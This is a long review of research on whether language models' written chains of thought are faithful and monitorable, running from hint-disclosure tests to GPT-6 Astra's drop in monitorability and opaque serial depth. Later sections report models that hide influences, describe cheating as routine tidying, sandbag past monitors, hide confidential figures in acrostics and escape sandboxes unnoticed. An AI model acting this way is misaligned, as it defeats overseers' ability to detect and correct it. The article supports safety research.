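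Results on addition problems supported this explanation. Models added 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers, and larger models changed their answers less often than smaller ones on the same sums. A model of any given size changed its answer more often when it had more numbers to add.

One of this work's authors wrote in a later discussion that the results did not clearly show faithfulness falling with size, though people often cite them as evidence that larger models are less faithful. The results showed only less positive evidence of faithfulness in larger models, partly because of how the measure works. Each question has a single correct answer, so if a model is nearly always right, its answers have little room to change. Suppose a small model is right 60% of the time without reasoning and 80% with it. Its answers must change on at least 20% of the questions and could change on as many as 60%. If a large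 model is right 95% of the time without reasoning and 97% with it, its answers can change on at most 8%, however much it depends on its reasoning.

The author suggested repeating the size comparison with mistakes inserted into the reasoning, which can turn a right answer into a wrong one and so make a model's reliance on that reasoning easier to detect.

### Models that always pick the same letter

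Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the comparison with three families of open models and found that weak models often choose the same letter whatever the question. The smallest Pythia model, with 70 million parameters, gave the same answer with and without reasoning on 99.6% of algebra problems, and was right about a quarter of the time either way. On TruthfulQA, it scored 100% without reasoning because the correct answer was always A. When the researchers shuffled the options, it scored 26%. Because its answers hardly ever change, the original measure makes it look as if it doesn't need its reasoning, even though it can't do the task.

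To correct for this, Bentham and colleagues had each model answer twice without reasoning, with the options in a different order each time, and recorded how often it chose the same letter. They divided the original measure by this rate:

normalised score = (share of answers that stay the same with reasoning) ÷ (share of letters that stay the same after shuffling)

Suppose a weak model keeps its answer 99% of the time when it adds reasoning, and keeps the same answer letter 99% of the time when the options are shuffled. Its score is the first figure divided by the second, which is 1. A strong model might keep its answer 76% of the time but its letter only 30% of the time, because the correct option has moved. Its score is 0.76 ÷ 0.30, or about 2.5. A higher score means less reliance, so the strong model appears to rely on its text less than the weak one does. The uncorrected figures of 76%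 and 99% suggested the opposite.

This correction flattened most of the peak among the Pythia models. Letter bias might also explain why reliance seemed to rise with size among Anthropic's smaller models, but Bentham and colleagues could not check this without access to them. The correction affected the decline among larger models less. In Llama 2, a Meta family of models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, reliance fell with size with or without the correction. The decline began at about 1 billion parameters in Pythia and apparently below 7 billion in Llama 2, so 13 billion is not a general turning point.

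Differences in accuracy accounted for 74% of the variation in the normalised score, compared with 2.5% for the original measure. Bentham and colleagues concluded that a score so closely tied to accuracy is too crude to measure faithfulness. That criticism is fair, but it applies less to the score as a measure of reliance, since models probably need their written reasoning less on questions they find easy.

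Llama 2's results on individual tasks fit this explanation. On the harder science questions, the share of answers that stayed the same rose from 67% in the smallest model to 76% in the largest. In algebra, where even the largest model was right only 35% of the time with reasoning, the share fell from 46% to 39%. The algebra figures are weak evidence, though, because a model that is mostly guessing may change its answer at random.

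### Editing a step when the right answer is known

A better test would use problems that models can't solve without writing out their reasoning, and for which the effect of any change to that reasoning is exactly predictable. Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, built such a test from four letters in four numbered boxes. The model reads a list of swaps and writes down the full arrangement after each one.

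Suppose the boxes start as A B C D and the model has to swap positions 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 3 and 4, then 1 and 4. The swaps produce B A C D, B C A D, B C D A and finally A C D B. The experimenter then replaces the second arrangement with D C A B and has the model continue from there. If the model works from the edited text, it will write D C B A and then A C B D. If it has kept track of the boxes internally, it can still reach A C D B. There are 24 possible arrangements, so a model that guesses will be right about 4% of the time.

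Xin gave 1,800 problems with between 2 and 24 swaps to 25 open models, none larger than 14 billion parameters. The results for the fully trained versions of Alibaba's Qwen3, in per cent, were:

| Qwen3 size | Right without text, 2 swaps | Right without text, 4 or more swaps | Right with text, 24 swaps | Followed the edit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.6 billion | 8.7 | 4.3 | 2.7 | 17.8 |
| 1.7 billion | 23.3 | 5.0 | 44.7 | 85.4 |
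| 4 billion | 46.3 | 4.8 | 85.0 | 91.3 |
| 8 billion | 44.7 | 5.1 | 69.3 | 94.1 |
| 14 billion | 58.3 | 3.9 | 99.7 | 99.6 |

Every model was close to guessing on problems with four or more swaps when it didn't write out its steps. When the largest Qwen3 wrote them out, it was almost always right even after 24 swaps, and it followed the edited arrangement almost every time. Google's Gemma 3 followed the edit 27% of the time at 1 billion parameters and 98% at 12 billion, while Llama 3 rose from 7% at 1 billion to 73% at 8 billion. Post-training by itself made little difference. Qwen3 models of 4 billion parameters or more differed by less than three percentage points with and without post-training, on problems where the model's own steps had been right up to the edit.

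Xin concludes that larger models rely on their steps more when a task is beyond what they can do internally. The smallest models' low scores are hard to interpret, however, because a model that can't apply a swap correctly can't follow an edit either. Across all the models, the rate of following edits correlated almost perfectly with how accurately they wrote their own steps (r = 0.99). When the smallest Qwen3 failed to follow the edit, it usually wrote something else that was wrong, and it recovered the true arrangement in only 3% of all cases.

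To allow for this, Xin looked only at problems where the model had written every step correctly up to the edit. The smallest Qwen3 then followed the edit 44% of the time, and the rate still rose with size. But a model can get the early steps right and slip on later ones, so this doesn't fully remove the effect of ability. A safer reading is that no model had another way to solve the longer problems, and that larger models were better at working from what they had written. This is still good news for monitoring, because these models got more capable without becoming any more able to do the task without writing out their steps.

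The experiment used one artificial task, with Qwen3's thinking mode turned off, in which the model writes a long chain of thought before answering. Xin also tried to find out how reliance changes during pretraining by testing saved versions of the model OLMo 2, but none did the task well enough to tell.

### Which steps change the outcome?

An edit shows that an answer depends on the text, but usually not which of the model's own steps led it there. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured this without altering the text. They took the reasoning up to a given step, had the model continue from there 50 times, and counted how often it reached its original final answer. They then did the same with the next step included. The importance of that step is the difference:

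importance = (chance of the answer after the step) − (chance before it)

In one solution to a competition geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem set-up and would check again. This step did not change the chance that it would reach its final answer. Later it wrote, in very similar words, that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. That step uncovered a wrong sign and raised the chance from about 52% to about 94%, an importance of 0.42. A person reading the two sentences would have little reason to expect such different effects.

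Most steps made no measurable difference to the answer. In the smallest model tested, a Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters, only about 2% of steps clearly changed the answer's probability by more than ten percentage points. Such steps were more common on harder problems. Nearly every solution to a problem from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, contained at least one such step, while many solutions to grade-school problems contained none.

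Du and colleagues also looked for responses in which the model was more likely than not to reach the correct answer at every step from the first. Their share rose from 25% in the 1.7-billion-parameter model to 39% in an 8-billion-parameter one. When the smaller model used its thinking mode, the share rose from 24% to 61%. The researchers left out the longest thinking-mode responses, which probably came from harder problems, so the true increase may be smaller.

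They interpret this as more problems being "effectively solved before the response begins". But a high chance of success at the first step means that the model will probably be right after it has written the rest of its reasoning, not that it already has the answer. The largest Qwen3 in the box-swapping test is almost certain from the start to end up with the correct arrangement, so hardly any of its steps would count as important by this measure, even though it would be guessing without them. Du and colleagues accept that a logically necessary step can score zero if the model would have written something equivalent anyway. The rise from 25% to 39% therefore shows that larger models succeed more reliably, but not how much they need the text to do so.

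The measure is more useful for finding turning points, which AI judges were poor at recognising. Du and colleagues had several Qwen models read the solutions and rate the importance of each step. They compared the ratings with a ceiling that allowed for chance variation in their own measurements. The best judge without special training scored about a ninth of the ceiling on the main sets of problems and about a sixth on a separate set.

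Training judges to identify important steps helped mainly when the final answer was wrong. The trained judges reached about half the ceiling on incorrect solutions, but only 10 to 20% of it on correct ones. Even among the 0.5% of steps that the better-performing judges rated most important, at most 16% actually mattered in correct solutions to the main problems, compared with 55 to 60% in incorrect ones. Incorrect solutions may be easier to judge because the decisive step is often the last one, where the model states an answer that its reasoning hasn't led up to.

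The researchers didn't test people, who might notice different things. But some of the missing information is probably not in the text. For example, whether catching a wrong sign changes the outcome depends on how likely the model was to catch it later anyway, which the text doesn't show. Even if a reader can follow every line of a solution and the model needed most of them, the reader may not be able to tell where the model could have gone wrong.

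### Does need explain the pattern?

Korbak and colleagues argue that a transformer can solve long problems only by writing out some of the steps. This necessity argument could reconcile these results. As models grow, they should rely less on written reasoning for the same questions, but still rely on it heavily for problems that are too long to solve internally.

Most of the evidence fits the idea that models depend more on written reasoning when a problem is harder for them. In the 2023 experiment, larger models changed their answers less on the same sums, while no model could manage four box swaps without writing out its reasoning. Jia and Mu found that Gemma followed altered numbers far more often on hard arithmetic than on easy problems. Llama 3.1 8B showed the same contrast, with the rate rising from about 12% on easy problems to about 78% on hard arithmetic. Llama was also weaker on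 their questions, with 42% right overall compared with Gemma's 68%, and it followed inserted errors about twice as often.

*Fragile Thoughts* (2026) reports that leaving out steps from mathematical reasoning hardly affected most large models, while Ministral 3B, a small model from Mistral, lost 15 percentage points of accuracy. Large models also coped better with errors inserted into the reasoning. Xin attributes the apparent conflict with the box-swapping results to what a model can recover from the question. A wrong sum usually conflicts with numbers the model can still read, so a capable model can redo it. To correct an edit to the boxes, the model would have to notice that a valid arrangement was wrong and repeat every earlier swap. Larger models can therefore be better both at repairing a bad step and at using a step they can't easily check.

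These size comparisons all leave out the largest reasoning models. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS (120 billion). They trained probes, small programs that predict a model's final answer from its activations, and applied them at each point in the chain of thought. They also cut the reasoning short to make the model answer early, and had another AI judge whether the text so far had revealed a conclusion.

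On general-knowledge questions that mostly require recall, the probes could often predict the answer almost from the start, well before it could be inferred from the text. In one case, R1 wrote that it needed to recall a historical term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence in the eventual answer stayed above 90%. On graduate-level science questions, the probes' predictions improved only gradually, and for R1, predictions from the text improved at nearly the same rate. The contrast between easy and hard questions was weaker in GPT-OSS.

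Boppana and colleagues also compared R1 with smaller models trained on its output, using the general-knowledge questions. A probe could generally predict the answer earlier in larger models, although results were similar for the models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. In the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe predicted the answer poorly until the second half of the reasoning. This extends the necessity argument's prediction to a large model, though R1 and the smaller models also differ in how they learned to reason.

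Even on hard problems, a model may need only part of what it writes. Boppana and colleagues stopped R1's reasoning on the graduate-level questions as soon as the probe was 80% confident, and used the probe's answer. This kept 97% of the original accuracy and halved the number of tokens. The rest of the text may have served as a check, but it usually didn't change the answer.

A model that needs written reasoning to answer correctly must rely on it when it succeeds, but text can also influence a model that doesn't need it. Gemma followed inserted errors 54% of the time on "global facts", a subject that mainly tests knowledge and rarely requires long calculations. Its own answer was probably uncertain, so it adopted a confidently worded false statement. On the logic questions in the 2023 experiment, reasoning often changed the answer but rarely improved it.

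A model that resists an inserted error may still need its written reasoning. Jia and Mu tested a small model trained on R1's reasoning, and it followed inserted errors only 17% of the time on their hardest set, though it normally answered only 20% of those questions correctly. It seems to have learned to check its work as it writes. If it catches a mistake by working through the problem again in text, it still relies on its reasoning as a whole. Tests that alter one step may therefore underestimate how much reasoning models depend on what they write. Nobody has yet run such a test across a wide range of model sizes with thinking mode on.

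The necessity argument also supports monitoring less than it may seem to. Korbak and colleagues note that a model may write down the calculations it needs but leave out the incriminating reasoning, if that part is short enough to do internally. The length at which a problem requires written reasoning can also change as models grow. Qwen3's success rate on two swaps without writing rose from 9% to 58% with model size, and Xin expects reliance on written reasoning for such short chains to fall eventually. The same could happen at four or eight swaps in larger models. Measuring accuracy without written reasoning would give early warning, since it can start to rise while models still follow nearly every edit.

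## Does written reasoning reveal what drove the answer, and is that changing?

Chains of thought often reveal what drove a model's answer, but they omit influences often enough that a factor's absence is only weak evidence that it played no part. In OpenAI's 2025 tests, models became easier to monitor when they thought for longer, and reinforcement learning did little to make them harder to monitor. But the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, revealed less than its predecessor's, mostly because Astra wrote less of it. Researchers disagree about whether greater intelligence alone explains the drop.

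### Planting a hint

Researchers usually test whether a model discloses what influenced its answer by adding a known influence to the prompt. They ask a multiple-choice question many times without a cue, then repeat it with a cue that points to one of the options, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C. If the model chooses C more often with the cue, the cue is changing its answers, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions it.

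Suppose a model picks C in 20 of 100 attempts without the remark and in 80 of 100 with it. The professor's remark then accounts for about 60 of those 80 answers, since the model would have picked C about 20 times anyway. If 30 of the 80 chains credit the professor, the model disclosed the influence in at most half of those 60 cases. Nobody can tell which 60 answers the remark changed, so this rate describes the whole group and can't show whether any single chain hid the influence.

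*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) tested whether OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude 1.0 would mention cues that influenced their answers. In some tests, the right answer to every worked example in the prompt was A, and in others, the user suggested an answer. When the cue pointed to a wrong option, accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points, and the models wrote plausible arguments for the wrong answers. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported the cued answer, and only one mentioned the cue.

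Those models wrote out steps only because the prompt asked for them. Reasoning models did better, but still performed poorly. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time on average and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Both models did so less often on harder questions.

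OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has the closest results for a model from late 2026, and they are mixed. In a health-advice test called Patient Opinion, a planted cue shifted Astra's answers, but its chain of thought gave reasons that looked independent of the cue. A monitor that read only the reasoning therefore did worse with Astra than with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, even on chains of similar length. Yet Astra's final answers credited the cue more often than Sol's did, both in this test and in one built on graduate-level science questions. OpenAI scored how well a monitor detected the cue and did not count mentions of it, so there is no 2026 percentage to compare with Chen and colleagues' 25% and 39%.

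### How much does silence prove?

A model told that a professor favours C can easily answer C within a single forward pass, without needing to write anything about the professor. A hint test therefore mostly measures the model's tendency to mention such influences. Korbak and colleagues' argument that models need to write out some of their reasoning applies instead to misbehaviour that takes many dependent steps. A model that never mentions the professor might still be unable to plan a complicated fraud without writing the plan down.

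*Monitorability as a Free Gift* cites earlier work in which models were easier to monitor on tasks that required multi-step computation, but its own experiments found lower monitorability on harder tasks. These findings seem to conflict, perhaps because the paper's experiments relied mainly on hints. A hint usually stays just as easy to use when the question gets harder, so the model has more reason to rely on it but no more need to write about it.

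The objection has limits, because many of the influences people worry about are as simple as a hint. A model may need no written steps to flatter a user, favour one company's product or mark down an applicant with a foreign name. Deciding to do badly on a test can also take very little reasoning. A model's failure to mention a hint it used is therefore a fair warning that it may not mention these influences either. It is much weaker evidence of whether a monitor would miss a long piece of sabotage.

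A chain of thought can also omit things harmlessly. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) give the example of a model that does a long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. The text leaves out part of the computation, but any reader who knows that fact can follow it. The researchers argue that complete faithfulness is too strict a standard, and prefer to ask whether a monitor can work out the specific information it needs.

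### Scoring the monitor's guesses

OpenAI built its main set of tests around that question. *Monitoring Monitorability*, which OpenAI published in December 2025, contains 13 evaluations in 24 environments, and they fall into three groups:

- Intervention tests are a broader form of the hint test. The experimenter changes something in the model's surroundings, and the monitor has to detect whether the change affected the answer.
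- Process tests use problems with only a few possible routes to a solution, such as a mathematics problem that yields only to certain theorems. Human experts list the routes, and the monitor has to tell which steps the model took.
- Outcome-property tests ask the monitor to predict something that the experimenter can check independently, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task.

Some of the tests involve misbehaviour, bias or flattery, while others are neutral and cover only how the model did an ordinary task. The neutral tests are useful because they would still work if models stopped misbehaving, though OpenAI does not know how well they predict a monitor's performance on real misconduct.

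In each test, one model does the task and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first model did. The score, called g-mean², multiplies the monitor's true positive rate by its true negative rate. If a monitor catches 90% of the cases where a model cheated and clears 80% of the cases where it didn't, the score is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A monitor that flags every case has a true positive rate of 1 and a true negative rate of 0, so it scores 0. One that guesses at random, with even odds, scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so a score of 0.3 is barely better than guessing.

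Noise easily distorts intervention tests. Suppose a hint has no effect on a model. If the experimenter samples 30 answers with the hint and 30 without it, the hinted answer will still appear more often with the hint about half the time, by chance alone. The test then penalizes the monitor for not detecting an influence that never existed.

Guan and colleagues dealt with this by using 18 of the 30 answers in each group to decide whether the hint had a real effect, and scoring the monitor on the other 12. A question qualifies only if the measured effect is more than 1.96 times its standard error. If a model chose the hinted option 12 times out of 18 with the hint and 4 times out of 18 without it, the effect is 0.44 and the threshold is about 0.29, so the question qualifies. If the counts were 6 and 4, the effect would be only 0.11 and the question would be excluded. Scoring on separate answers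 matters because the answers that helped a question qualify are likely to exaggerate the effect.

The correction removed one apparent sign of decline. In the original study, late in one of OpenAI's training runs, monitors seemed to get worse at detecting sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance. Guan and colleagues found that the model was hardly sandbagging by about step 600. Many of its wrong answers were ordinary mistakes, and often they didn't match the wrong answer the hint had suggested. With the new filter, fewer than 10% of the questions qualified after that point, too few to report a score.

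### Thinking time, training and size

OpenAI found that most leading reasoning models were fairly easy to monitor in 2025. Monitors that read the chain of thought did far better than those that were given only actions and final answers. But scores were very low on Scruples, a test of whether a model's reasoning reveals that it is going along with the user.

Models that thought for longer were generally easier to monitor. The simplest explanation is that a longer chain of thought gives the monitor more to read. Monitorability also improved when OpenAI asked follow-up questions, such as whether the model had made meaningful use of a hint, especially where the model had originally done little thinking. Most of the extra information came from the chain of thought the model wrote before its follow-up reply, rather than the reply itself.

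Reinforcement learning made little difference to monitorability in two large OpenAI training runs. Monitorability rose during the early steps and then stayed roughly level. OpenAI had thought several things might lower it, including limits on length, random drift and indirect pressure to avoid lines of thought that tend to end in penalised answers, but none had a material effect at that scale. Two runs from one company are not much evidence, and OpenAI warned that much larger runs might turn out differently.

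A bigger model does more computation for each token it writes, so more of its reasoning can happen in the activations instead of the text. To study the effect of size, OpenAI trained models whose pretraining compute varied about a hundredfold, then gave them all reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and coding problems. The researchers ran each model at several levels of reasoning effort. They found that a small model that thought for longer was easier to monitor than an equally capable larger model that thought for less time.

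Developers can therefore trade some accuracy and extra computation for monitorability. Suppose a large model at low effort solves 70% of a set of problems and has a monitorability score of 0.5, while a smaller one solves 69% with a score of 0.7 but needs three times as much computing power. OpenAI uses the term "monitorability tax" for both the extra computation and the lost capability. The tax appeared small in its experiments, but the evidence is fairly thin, because OpenAI trained each model only once and one of the middle sizes was well off the trend. The smaller model might also do worse on unfamiliar tasks, since the capability tests resembled the training problems. And a developer at the frontier has no smaller model that can match its best one at full effort, so it can't gain much monitorability this way for the most advanced work.

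Monitors also did better when they were larger or reasoned for longer. Extra reasoning helped a monitor more when it could read the chain of thought than when it saw only actions. This is encouraging for using a weaker but trusted model to watch a stronger one, because the weaker model could make up some of the difference by reasoning for longer. But that depends on the stronger model's chain of thought remaining informative.

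### Does reinforcement learning improve monitorability?

Chen and colleagues had also seen disclosure of hints rise early in reinforcement learning, then level off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, a February 2026 paper from Harvard, tested how general this effect is. The researchers trained two small models for 800 steps on different kinds of problem. The models were Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output. The reward depended only on the answer's correctness and format. A larger Qwen model acted as the monitor.

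The average changes in g-mean² on science, coding and general questions were:

| Training data | Best gain in steps 0–300 | Further gain in steps 300–800 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All four kinds | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Most of the improvement came early, whatever the training data. The early figures probably overstate the gain a little, because they record the best score in the first 300 steps, and the best of several noisy scores tends to beat the starting score even if training changes nothing. The differences between the rows are still informative. Instruction-following problems, which reward a model for meeting stated constraints on its response, helped the most. Science problems helped the least, and for Qwen3-4B they made monitorability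 on coding and sandbagging tests considerably worse.

Adding instruction-following data late in training also worked. The researchers trained models for 600 steps on the other three kinds of problem, then for 600 more on instruction following alone. Qwen3-4B's score peaked at 0.64, compared with 0.54 for a version trained without such data. The DeepSeek model's score peaked at 0.57, compared with 0.42. The models with the late addition trained for 400 more steps in total, but the table shows only small gains late in training, which suggests that the extra steps were not the main reason for the difference.

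The models did not reliably become easier to monitor as they got better at the tasks. The correlation between capability and monitorability was weak, and its sign varied by subject and model. In mathematics, it was positive for the DeepSeek model and negative for Qwen3-4B. Letting the models write longer responses during training sometimes raised their performance but reduced the gain in monitorability, and training on very hard problems brought almost no gain.

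The way monitorability rose makes the "free gift" look less valuable. It probably rose because the models' responses became more uniform and the models paid more attention to the prompt, not because their answers depended more on their reasoning. A model that attends more closely to the prompt is more likely to mention a hint placed there. But that closer attention might not help reveal an influence from elsewhere, such as a preference the model picked up in training.

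These were tiny models by 2026 standards. But across these models, Chen and colleagues' results, and OpenAI's two training runs, the pattern for reinforcement learning up to early 2026 was fairly consistent, with a gain in the first few hundred steps and little change after that.

### Astra reveals less

OpenAI tested Astra with the same group of evaluations and a few newer ones, using GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor. It found that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol when the monitor saw only the reasoning, easier when it saw only the actions and outputs, and generally harder when it saw everything.

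Most of the loss came from shorter chains of thought, which often left out or weakened the evidence that the monitor needed. Astra also wrote empty or nearly empty chains more often. The difference was largest at medium effort, where Astra's chains were much shorter than Sol's. When OpenAI compared chains of similar length, the gap mostly closed on three tests: one where the model pursues a hidden harmful goal alongside its assigned work, one with coding tasks that can't be completed honestly, and one with health questions that lack important evidence.

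Comparing chains of equal length helps find the cause but understates the practical problem, because the chains Astra writes in deployment are short. The comparison at medium effort is closer to what a company monitoring Astra would see.

Astra remained harder to monitor even when it wrote at length on two tests: Patient Opinion, where it gave independent-looking reasons, and a test involving destructive actions. In the impossible coding tasks, its wording also made monitoring harder. Sol tended to write that it was bypassing a constraint, while Astra often described the same workaround as ordinary tidying of the code into modules. OpenAI considers this consistent with more motivated reasoning, but not clear evidence of deliberate concealment. That possibility is worrying because a model that describes its cheating as routine work could mislead a monitor without planning to.

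The improvement in monitoring from actions is smaller than it looks. Some of it is real, because Astra's final answers credited planted cues more often. But in one test, both models copied confidential financial figures into a document where they did not belong. Sol used subtle methods, such as acrostics and image captions, while Astra scored better because it usually put the figures in encoded comments that were easy to spot. On two other tests, Sol's lower score came largely from the monitor's mistakes about Sol rather than from any improvement in Astra.

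An agent's actions are enough to expose many serious kinds of misconduct, such as deleting a database or stealing a password. Sandbagging is much harder to detect because a deliberately wrong answer can look exactly like an honest mistake. When OpenAI told Sol and Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, the first layer of its production monitoring system, which sees everything, caught almost none of the sandbagging from either model. This blind spot existed before Astra, but a monitor designed to find sandbagging in the reasoning could cover it for Sol. Astra could evade that monitor when told to because it had greater control over its chain of thought.

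Astra's reasoning also became harder to read. AISI tested the model before its release and found that it reasoned in a more compressed style than Sol or GPT-5.5. AISI could generally understand the reasoning, but phrases with no clear meaning had become more common. It expected some of these to make sense with the right context. It also had early evidence that Astra's reasoning became less readable in the later turns of a long task. Outside users get summaries instead of the raw reasoning, and up to 80% of these were missing on long simulated cyberattacks.

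OpenAI released Astra anyway because, it said, Astra behaves better than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. But misbehaviour is flagged only if it is noticed, so a model that reveals less could get fewer flags without behaving better. OpenAI also ran tests that avoid this problem by checking conduct directly, but Astra often wrote in its reasoning that it thought it was being tested. The company acknowledges that another drop or two of this size would leave it with much less confidence in its current monitoring.

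### A forecast and its first results

AISI had predicted a decline of this kind four months earlier, in its May 2026 forecast. Taylor identified more than twenty ways oversight could get worse and estimated how likely and how severe the main ones would be before AI fully automates AI research. Taylor considered the chain of thought the most informative source available to monitors, and one of the most vulnerable. Watching actions would provide a minimum level of oversight, but not enough, and tools for examining a model's activations were not mature enough to take over. In a personal note, Taylor described the state of oversight at the time as "Not great, not terrible".

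Taylor and colleagues reported in December that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than expected. The forecast was therefore right about the direction but underestimated the pace on some points. It covered a period with no fixed end date, and parts of it came true within seven months. Several people worked on both reports, so the second is not an independent check on the first, but it is based on measurements, while the forecast relied mostly on interviews and published research.

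One of those measurements concerns actions, where OpenAI had found an improvement. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, AISI had models try to break out of a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a program can reach. The monitor saw their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models and 32% for the newest model AISI tested, which was unnamed.

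The 45% excludes the runs in which Mythos refused to try, which made up 64% of runs across the test. If it refused at the same rate in the weakest sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs there. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

This is consistent with OpenAI's finding that Astra's actions were easier to monitor. To succeed in AISI's test, a model had to both escape and go unnoticed, so the success rate would rise if models got better at hacking but no better at hiding. OpenAI's score measures only whether the monitor was right. The two results suggest that actions can remain fairly revealing on average even as the number of successful, unnoticed attacks rises.

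凤凰网 reports that AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. The December findings also show that the decline extends beyond OpenAI's models, which is relevant to what caused it.

### Is greater intelligence enough to explain the drop?

OpenAI's researchers attribute Astra's lower monitorability mainly to a jump in intelligence. A more intelligent model can do more reasoning without writing it down, and a model that follows instructions better can also follow instructions about its reasoning. They have also suggested that reasoning and communication are becoming less distinct, because an agent now switches constantly between private reasoning, messages to users and instructions to tools. Training it to write brief, tactful messages could make its reasoning brief and tactful too.

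OpenAI has tried to rule out some other causes of Astra's greater control over its reasoning. It is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the chain of thought during training, and quite confident that changes to the architecture are not the cause. Unlike in earlier models, this control grew during reinforcement learning. It increased along with the ability to solve problems without written reasoning.

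Critics accept that intelligence explains part of the drop but think the drop was too large and sudden for intelligence to explain all of it. By AISI's estimate, the difficulty of the mathematics problems Astra could solve without written reasoning rose nearly ninefold in one generation, while its other abilities improved much less abruptly. Critics also point to the reversal of OpenAI's March finding that more reinforcement learning made models less able to control their reasoning. Something about the training may have changed, such as the introduction of Astra's looped layers or the many discussions in pretraining data of how AI companies read chains of thought. Some critics also think the losses are concentrated in tests where an honest account would be incriminating.

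The first of these arguments is weaker than it seems, because AISI warned that Astra may have been trained on some of the mathematics problems. That would inflate its score and exaggerate the break from the trend. The reversal on reinforcement learning is harder to dismiss, because it comes from OpenAI's own measurements. It is also not an obvious result of greater intelligence, since reinforcement learning had been making earlier models more intelligent too.

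In its November experiments, OpenAI linked perplexity to reasoning without text, and reinforcement learning to control over the chain of thought. Some architectural changes also improved reasoning without text, and training on model-written text could also increase control. OpenAI concluded that models will become harder to monitor as it scales them up. But several of these causes are choices a developer makes, which complicates OpenAI's original explanation, "greater intelligence". That phrase covers all of the causes only in the loose sense that developers make such choices to get better models. The experiments also measured two abilities that are likely to affect monitorability, but did not measure monitorability itself.

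The two sides may disagree less than they appear to. Most of Astra's loss of monitorability comes from its shorter chains of thought, as one would expect from a model that needs to write less. That part of OpenAI's explanation is well supported, but it does not explain why Astra was still harder to monitor on Patient Opinion and destructive actions when it wrote at length, or why it described cheating in milder terms than Sol did. Those differences look more like changes in what the model tends to write, which greater ability alone would not produce.

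Comparing Astra with equally capable models from other companies could help show why it is hard to monitor. If those models were just as hard to monitor despite different training, capability would be the likelier cause. Large differences would point to something in how OpenAI trained Astra. OpenAI has released most of its tests so that other developers can run them, but none have published results so far.

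Developers could also train pairs of models that differ in one respect, such as whether they have looped layers or were trained on documents about monitoring, and run the full set of monitorability tests on each. OpenAI is in the best position to do this, and its November experiments were a start. Testing saved versions of Astra from different points in its training would also help. If monitorability fell during reinforcement learning while the ability to reason without text stayed level, the reinforcement learning would be the cause.

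The critics' claim about incriminating tasks may be the easiest to check. A model that writes less because it needs less written reasoning should do so whether or not the task is incriminating. Researchers could pair tasks that take the same number of steps and differ only in whether an honest account would look bad, such as moving a file with permission and moving it without. If Astra's reasoning shrinks equally in both, the critics are probably wrong. If it shrinks mainly when permission is missing, the model has learned something about what its readers look for, and making it think longer would not be enough to fix the problem.

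## How much can models work out without writing it down?

GPT-6 Astra can solve some mathematics problems that would take a strong student half an hour or more, without writing down any reasoning. The best models of a year earlier could do this only for problems that would take the student a few minutes. The size of the improvement is uncertain, because many of the tests are now too easy for Astra and it may have seen some of the questions. Better pretraining probably explains part of the improvement, and a deeper architecture may explain some of the rest. Models still seem to need text for longer problems, but some new architectures could remove that need.

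### The limit on unwritten steps

A network with 60 layers can perform at most 60 layers of computation in sequence before it produces the first token of its answer. If it writes 100 tokens of reasoning first, that limit rises to about 6,000.

This is a rough ceiling. It treats a layer as one step, although each layer performs many operations, and it ignores how little information a single token can carry. It also leaves out parallel work. Adding 16 numbers one after another takes 15 additions, but a network that adds them in pairs, then adds the pair totals, and so on, needs only four rounds. Many problems that people solve step by step have shortcuts like this, though others probably don't. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) point out in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* that, under widely believed conjectures, some kinds of planning can't be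 done by a shallow computation.

Models can also fall far short of the ceiling. The box-swapping problems in Xin's experiment have a shortcut. Any two swaps combine into a single rearrangement, so in principle 24 swaps need only five rounds of combining. Yet none of the models managed even four swaps without text, although the larger ones had dozens of layers. They probably had enough depth but hadn't learned to use it. No-CoT ability can therefore improve a good deal without changing the architecture.

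Layers are hard to compare between designs, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues break a network down into simple operations on one or two numbers. They then count the operations in the longest sequence between one piece of readable text and the next, and call this count the opaque serial depth. For Google's Gemma 3 models, they calculated upper limits of 4,490 operations at 1 billion parameters and 11,662 at 27 billion, so the limit is only 2.6 times as high for a model with 27 times as many parameters.

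Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, count operations slightly differently and give a rule of thumb for standard transformers:

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

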